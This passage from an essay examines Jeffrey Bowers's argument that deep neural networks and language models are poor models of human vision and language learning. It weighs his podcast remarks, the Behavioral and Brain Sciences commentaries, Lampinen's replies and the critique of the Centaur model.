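$$\text{John} \otimes \text{lover} + \text{Mary} \otimes \text{loved}$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one code by every number in the other and keeps all the results, so swapping John and Mary changes the total. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) builds similar role codes into a network, which can then answer questions such as "what shape is the yellow object?". The scheme is symbolic but uses only lists of numbers, so Bowers can ask for symbols without giving up networks.

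Other recent results are mixed. In *COGITAO* (2025), researchers combined 28 basic operations on objects in a grid into millions of puzzles. Leading models they trained as baselines consistently failed on new combinations. *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) reports that a specially designed network did better on new combinations of handwritten digits. Bowers acknowledged on the podcast that massive models might become compositional without special design, and neither study rules that out.

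### Do children learn by predicting the next word?

Bowers said he was "blown away" by ChatGPT, which was less than five months old when the episode came out, but he doubts that it learned language as a child does. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of a text, and its makers then adjust it using people's feedback. Bowers finds it implausible that predicting the next word is a toddler's main objective. A toddler wants a cookie, or wants someone to agree that an animal is a doggy. He compares language models with DALL-E, an image generator. One of its pictures might win a painting competition, but nobody would call DALL-E the best theory of how people paint.

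The comparison doesn't show that children learn without prediction, and Middlebrooks said that prediction must surely be part of it. A child's goal can differ from how the child's brain learns: a toddler could want a cookie and still pick up grammar by guessing what comes next and learning from wrong guesses. Bowers's better evidence is that networks can learn things that people apparently can't.

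### Impossible languages

In English, a verb has to agree with its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet *are* on the table". Neural networks with no built-in knowledge of language can learn this from text. In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) found that such networks also learn agreement in sentences with structures that no natural language has and that people struggle to process. The networks used overlapping sets of connections for the natural and unnatural structures. Bowers recalled that some of the rules spanned more words than a person can hold in short-term memory. The study used recurrent networks, which process one word at a time, not the transformers behind ChatGPT.

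Bowers sees a parallel in vision. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard networks can learn to sort about a million images of random pixels, like the static on an old television, into a thousand arbitrary categories. The categories follow no pattern, so the network has to memorise the images, which no person could do.

Bowers argues that a learner with no inductive biases can learn anything but needs a huge amount of data, whereas children learn quickly because they are biased towards the kinds of language that people speak. So he thinks ChatGPT has not refuted Noam Chomsky, the linguist who argued that people are born with a "universal grammar". He claims only that people need some bias of this kind, not that networks support Chomsky's particular theory.

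A bias can come from simple physical limits rather than a set of grammatical rules. Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which Christian Tsvetkov and others added noise to a network's units, limited how active they could be, and forced the input through a narrow bottleneck, roughly as the optic nerve does. The network became much better at learning real photographs than random pixels, which is a more human-like bias, though the limits didn't help it recognise degraded photographs. Nobody has shown that similar limits would do the same for grammar.

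Julie Kallini and colleagues challenged the claim about language in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained language models on altered versions of English and found that the models learned some of these versions less easily than English. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald have since argued that language models, like infants, learn real languages more easily than impossible ones.

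*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) replies that the hard languages were just more complex or more random. Shuffling the words of every sentence makes a language harder for any learner, because it leaves less pattern to learn. Kallini's models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, including one that Mitchell and Bowers had devised. This is a strong reply to the view that the models' preferences match people's. But Bowers overstated the point on the podcast when he said that language models can learn anything "equally well", since some of these languages were harder.

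Two other papers from 2025 support Bowers's main point. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* concludes that language models fail to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* reaches a similar conclusion based on the probabilities that trained models give to sentences. It also calls Kallini's ranking of languages from less to more impossible arbitrary, because linguists have no settled theory of what human grammar rules out.

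That last objection is also a problem for Bowers. A child might be able to learn a structure that no known language has, even if adults struggle with it. Middlebrooks joked about speaking backwards to his son to find out. Bowers told him to "give it a go", though he thought it would be very hard.

### How much language does a child need?

The other half of Bowers's argument is about the amount of training data. He and his co-authors note that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on hundreds of billions of words. A child who heard 30,000 words a day would need about 9,000 years to hear 100 billion. On the podcast, Bowers mentioned people who reply that children hear a lot too, perhaps "50 million words a week". He was plainly guessing at the number, since it would mean more than 80 words a second, day and night.

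Bowers also thinks that most of the words around a child shouldn't count, because children learn from people who talk with them and not from background chatter. He cited studies by the psychologist Patricia Kuhl in which children didn't learn from hearing a foreign language on the radio or television. He was only "90% sure" of the details, and he thought the studies might have been about the sounds of speech. If so, they provide little evidence about how children learn grammar.

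The gap in quantity is real, but it exaggerates how much text a network needs for grammar alone, because GPT-3 also learned facts, writing styles and some computer code from those hundreds of billions of words. A fairer test would give a network only as much language as a child hears, then check how well it learns real grammar and whether it learns impossible grammar just as fast.

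## What do Bowers and the prediction-focused modellers disagree about?

Bowers says he is a fan of neural networks and objects only to what people say they reveal about the mind. On Brain Inspired, Middlebrooks asked why it should matter whether a network that looks for cancer in scans works as a person does. Bowers said that an engineer needn't care, even if the network has learned to spot a by-product of cancer instead of the cancer, as long as the diagnoses are right. He would happily ride home in a car that had been trained on trillions of simulated miles, but he would find it absurd to say that people learn to drive that way.

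He also gives networks credit for the swapped-letter result. People can usually read a word with two of its letters swapped. Yin, Biscione and Bowers (2023) compared a network's internal activity for a word and for altered versions of it. The two were more alike than Bowers expected, and the pattern across different alterations matched what psychologists had found in people. Middlebrooks wondered whether the network had seen a lot of typos in training, but Bowers didn't think it had seen any. Experience does matter for people, though. In Hebrew, swapping two letters often produces another word, and Hebrew readers are stricter about letter order than English readers. Bowers added that he could probably still make the network fail if he tried harder.

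The modellers' answers appeared in December 2023, when *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the commentaries and the authors' response. In seven of the commentaries, researchers took Bowers and his co-authors to be rejecting deep networks as models of vision. Bradley Love and Robert Mok, for example, accused them of "jettisoning" the networks. Bowers and colleagues flatly deny this. Their article had set out four ways forward, and the first was to keep working with standard networks but change their design and training until they explain psychological findings. They are right about what they wrote, but the misreading is understandable because they also think that models unable to process a photograph have so far taught researchers more about human vision than deep networks have.

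### Are laboratory pictures too artificial?

Middlebrooks raised a criticism that neuroscientists now make of their own field, that an experiment with a few simple, tightly controlled images may show how the brain handles that experiment but reveal little about how it works in the world. Networks trained on a huge variety of photographs ought to avoid this problem.

Bowers granted that artificial images can miss the big picture, but he defended them with the example of line drawings, which didn't exist until people began to draw on cave walls. He recalled a researcher, in the 1950s he thought, who kept his own child from seeing any line drawings for the child's first two or three years. When the child saw some, he recognised the objects at once. This sounds like Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks's 1962 study, in which the boy was 19 months old. One child is a tiny sample, but the result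 suggests that people see drawings with the same vision they use for real objects. If so, drawings are a fair way to find out what that vision relies on, and Bowers thinks the same of visual illusions.

Some critics worry about psychology's piecemeal experiments as well as its unnatural images. In 1973 Allen Newell, a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology, complained that psychologists were playing "20 questions" with nature, running one clever experiment after another without ever assembling the answers into an account of the whole mind. Love and Mok call the resulting findings "cognitive science trivia". DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, some of whom created Brain-Score, point out that a hypothesis about one special kind of image covers almost none of the images a person might see, and they doubt that such narrow hypotheses will ever add up to a general model.

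Bowers and his co-authors ask what other science refuses to break a complicated thing into parts. They also cite Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon (2005), who warned that natural images have complex and poorly understood statistics. An experimenter who alters a photograph therefore can't be sure that only one thing has changed.

By 2026 Bowers was having the same argument with Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in the comments on Lampinen's newsletter, Infinite Faculty. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, Lampinen draws on Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, to argue that broad, rich experience changes what a system learns. In one study, AI agents that learned language in an interactive three-dimensional world handled new combinations of words perfectly, while agents that learned from still images did much worse. Lampinen concludes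 that toy tasks can mislead, especially when researchers build into them the structure they hope to find in the mind.

Bowers replied that the people who take part in psychology experiments have had a lifetime of rich experience. A test with simple figures examines how they already see, and it can do the same for a network that has trained on millions of photographs. This is a good answer to the study of the agents, because that study was about training rather than testing.

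It doesn't answer Lampinen's other point, that a narrow task may have many solutions. Somebody could hand-build a model that judges whether two shapes from a small set are the same, but it might not explain how people judge sameness in general. Lampinen would rather change one factor at a time in natural scenes, as Geirhos's team did when they gave an image of a cat the texture of elephant skin. In the Infinite Faculty comments, Bowers said he didn't object to natural images. Both want controlled experiments, and they differ mainly over how much a result with simple figures can prove.

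### Must a model be able to process a photograph?

Researchers call a model "image-computable" if it takes actual images as input. Many of the commentators consider this a minimum requirement. Michael Spratling wrote that models that can't be scaled up to deal with images "are not worth evaluating", and Christopher Summerfield and Jessica Thompson called working with them "regressive".

Bowers and his co-authors call recognising photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry". They judge a model by the findings it explains, and they list models that explain a good deal without using photographs. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel drew wiring diagrams to explain why cells in V1 respond as they do. Gregory Francis and colleagues (2017) built a network that accepts only simple patterns but explains several forms of "crowding", in which neighbouring shapes make a shape hard to identify. Bowers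 and colleagues say that current deep networks can't explain these effects. Bowers agrees that a complete model of vision must eventually start from the image on the retina, but he doesn't think research has to begin there.

The best argument for requiring models to work from photographs is that it makes them easier to prove wrong. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) make this argument in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, as do Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*. A network gives an answer for any picture, so anyone can design a picture to expose its mistakes. Researchers can even create images on which two networks disagree, then ask people which network is right. Bowers's own case depends on such tests. He can list so many failures of deep networks because researchers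 could show them cats with elephant hide and planes with stray pixels. Researchers can't run the same tests on a model like JIM, which works from line drawings.

Lampinen offered Bowers an example of what an image-computable model can do. Researchers had long disagreed about whether the perirhinal cortex, a region known for its role in memory, also helps people perceive objects. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran images from the earlier experiments through a deep network, which stood in for a visual system without that region. If the network could do a task, the task didn't require the perirhinal cortex. On this analysis, the earlier results no longer contradicted each other. Bowers rejects the conclusion because he doesn't accept the network as a stand-in for human vision. But the network only has to do poorly on the same images as a person without a working perirhinal cortex would, and researchers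 can test that directly.

The two sides also use different evidence to decide which models are "best". Golan and colleagues defend calling networks the "current best" models because nothing else recognises objects about as well as people do, or predicts people's errors image by image. DiCarlo and colleagues add that Bowers offers no better model. Bowers and his co-authors reply that they have listed plenty, and that a model can't be much good if it fails most controlled experiments. Summerfield and Thompson complain that a model of crowding usually can't explain how the brain fills in missing parts of an image. Bowers and colleagues answer that current deep networks can't explain crowding or filling-in. Each side can win by choosing the data, and Golan and colleagues admit that no existing model of any kind explains both the results with natural images and the results of psychological experiments.

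### Will more data and better tasks close the gap?

Robert Geirhos, whose texture experiment Bowers admires, disagrees with him here. He, Felix Wichmann and Simon Kornblith call the differences between networks and people "a snapshot in time". Networks used to do badly on distorted images, and some now do as well as people or better. Some also prefer shape to texture about as strongly as people do. Wichmann and colleagues aren't surprised that networks trained to label still photographs fail other psychological tests, just as nobody expects a model of motion perception to predict how bright a surface looks. They see no evidence that better networks will keep failing.

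Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms*, are less hopeful about size alone, because they find that more accurate networks rely on less human-like features. But they also blame the training. They recommend training networks on computer-generated three-dimensional scenes, seen through two eyes, and on tasks such as predicting what comes next. They admit that training on video from cameras worn by people has so far helped little, perhaps because there was too little video.

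Bowers agrees with much of this. Human vision evolved from the vision of animals that never labelled anything, and people use it to walk around and pick things up as well as to name what they see. For those purposes, he says, the brain has to work out what scene produced the image on the retina, which a network that only labels photographs needn't do. Infinitely many scenes could produce the same image, so the brain must make assumptions about which are likely. Bowers expects more realistic training, perhaps of robots that move and grasp, to produce more human-like vision.

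But he doubts that training will be enough, because networks leave out so much biology. The brain has hundreds of types of neuron, which differ in shape, in how fast they conduct signals and in how long they add up their inputs. Neurons communicate by brief pulses called spikes, whose timing can carry information. The units in a standard deep network differ only in their connections, send no spikes and work in fixed time steps. Some researchers treat a network's long training as a substitute for evolution as well as for childhood learning. Bowers replies that evolution also changed the types of neuron and their arrangement, whereas training changes only the strengths of connections.

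Bowers's more specific example is the retina. Light passes through layers of cells and blood vessels before it reaches the receptors, and the eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it. People don't notice the blind spot because the brain fills it in. A network that receives a complete, equally sharp image has nothing to fill in, so more training on such images doesn't teach it to fill gaps. This shows how a quirk of biology can produce a particular feature of human vision. Bowers has no equally clear example for spikes or the variety of neurons, and he calls ignoring them "a big gamble" rather than a proven mistake.

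Middlebrooks brought up Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who has shown that a small circuit of neurons can produce the same behaviour in many different ways. Bowers accepted that if this holds more widely, a network without spikes might see as people do. But Marder's work also supports his main argument, because it means two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism.

Lampinen agreed, at least to some extent, that language models need too much data to be realistic, but thought this was much less clear for vision. Bowers replied that "children only live once", whereas even the networks said to learn from as much visual experience as a child gets go through the same data many times.

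### Is it enough to show that a model fails?

Several modellers want critics to do more than find faults. Michael Tarr asks for "less handwringing about what current models can't do". Love and Mok see little point in refuting models that everyone knows are wrong and incomplete, and would rather ask which model is most probable given the data. Lampinen challenged Bowers to add whatever is missing to an existing network without spoiling what it already does well. Golan and colleagues see Bowers's long list of published failures as a sign of a healthy field, because researchers responded to discoveries such as the texture bias by building better networks.

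Bowers's reply relies on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which would probably have exposed a claim as false if it were false. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, a post on Mayo's blog Error Statistics, explains that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had almost no chance of finding a flaw. Brain-Score is not a severe test, since networks that rely on texture can do well on it. A critic who shows this has learned something about the claim, even without a better network to offer. Love and Mok suggest choosing the most probable model, but that still requires deciding which data to include. Bowers and his co-authors think that if psychological experiments counted, models that can't process photographs would often win.

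Modellers have tried to go beyond correlation. Nicholas Sexton and Love (2022) let a network process a picture partway, then replaced its activity with a transformed version of the brain activity that the same picture had produced. The network still identified objects more often than chance. Love and Mok took this as evidence that the network and the brain represent objects in a similar way. Bowers and his co-authors found in the supplementary material that accuracy had fallen from about 80% to below 10% in one experiment, and from about 58% to below 2% in the other. They add that the transformation could turn the brain's information about shape into something like the network's information about texture, so even a better result wouldn't have ruled out a confound.

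Lampinen's example was a study in which researchers used a language model to choose sentences that should produce especially strong or weak activity in the brain's language areas. Brain scans confirmed the predictions. Bowers accepted that this was a proper experiment but not that it was a severe test, because the sentences that produced more activity were the more complex ones, as most people would have guessed. His objection is fair, though it's easy to call a prediction obvious after it has come true. He says he would be impressed by a model that accounts for a wide range of experiments in one domain. He considers his lab's swapped-letter study better evidence than the usual correlations.

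DiCarlo and colleagues also found weak points in Bowers's evidence. Two of the papers he cites tested networks without testing people. This hardly matters for the million images of static, which no person could memorise, but it matters for his own study with Puebla on judging whether shapes are the same. Nicholas Baker and James Elder studied how people use the arrangement of an object's parts, and reported an "enormous difference" between people and the networks they tested. When DiCarlo's group tried their experiment, some networks matched the human results as closely as the noise in the data allowed.

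Bowers thinks severe tests are rare partly because reviewers don't reward them. Commenting on Mayo's post, he said that NeurIPS had rejected MindSet twice and ICLR, another machine-learning conference, once. One reviewer complained that it was still unclear how to improve the networks after testing them. Bowers saw some progress in a recent Brain-Score competition that asked researchers to design tests that models would fail. He is not a neutral witness to the rejection of his own work, and a few chosen quotations can't establish how common the bias is. A reviewer may also reasonably ask what a new set of tests is for. Still, the remarks by Tarr and by Love and Mok show that some prominent researchers put less value on finding failures.

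One of his recent examples is Centaur, a language model trained further on people's responses in psychology experiments and described in *Nature* in 2025. Bowers says it predicted people's behaviour better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. He and his colleagues then changed its inputs. In a short-term memory test, it could often recall 256 digits correctly, whereas people manage about seven. In a reaction-time test, it could respond accurately in one millisecond, or in any other time they asked for.

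Both results can be true. Centaur's makers scored it on data held back from the experiments. If nobody in those experiments had to recall hundreds of digits, a superhuman memory would not have lowered its score. Centaur's recall of 256 digits is therefore strong evidence that it doesn't remember as people do, but it isn't evidence against using Centaur to predict what people do in similar experiments.

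Bowers's group submitted its findings to *Nature* as a commentary, which the journal rejected. The editor wrote that Centaur's makers had acknowledged that it "is not a theory" and that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations. Bowers told Error Statistics that it is not extreme to expect a model of human short-term memory to have a limited short-term memory. The group then tried *eLife*, which objected that different training might change the result on which the criticism depended. Bowers agreed that another model might pass the test, but said the one published in *Nature* does not.
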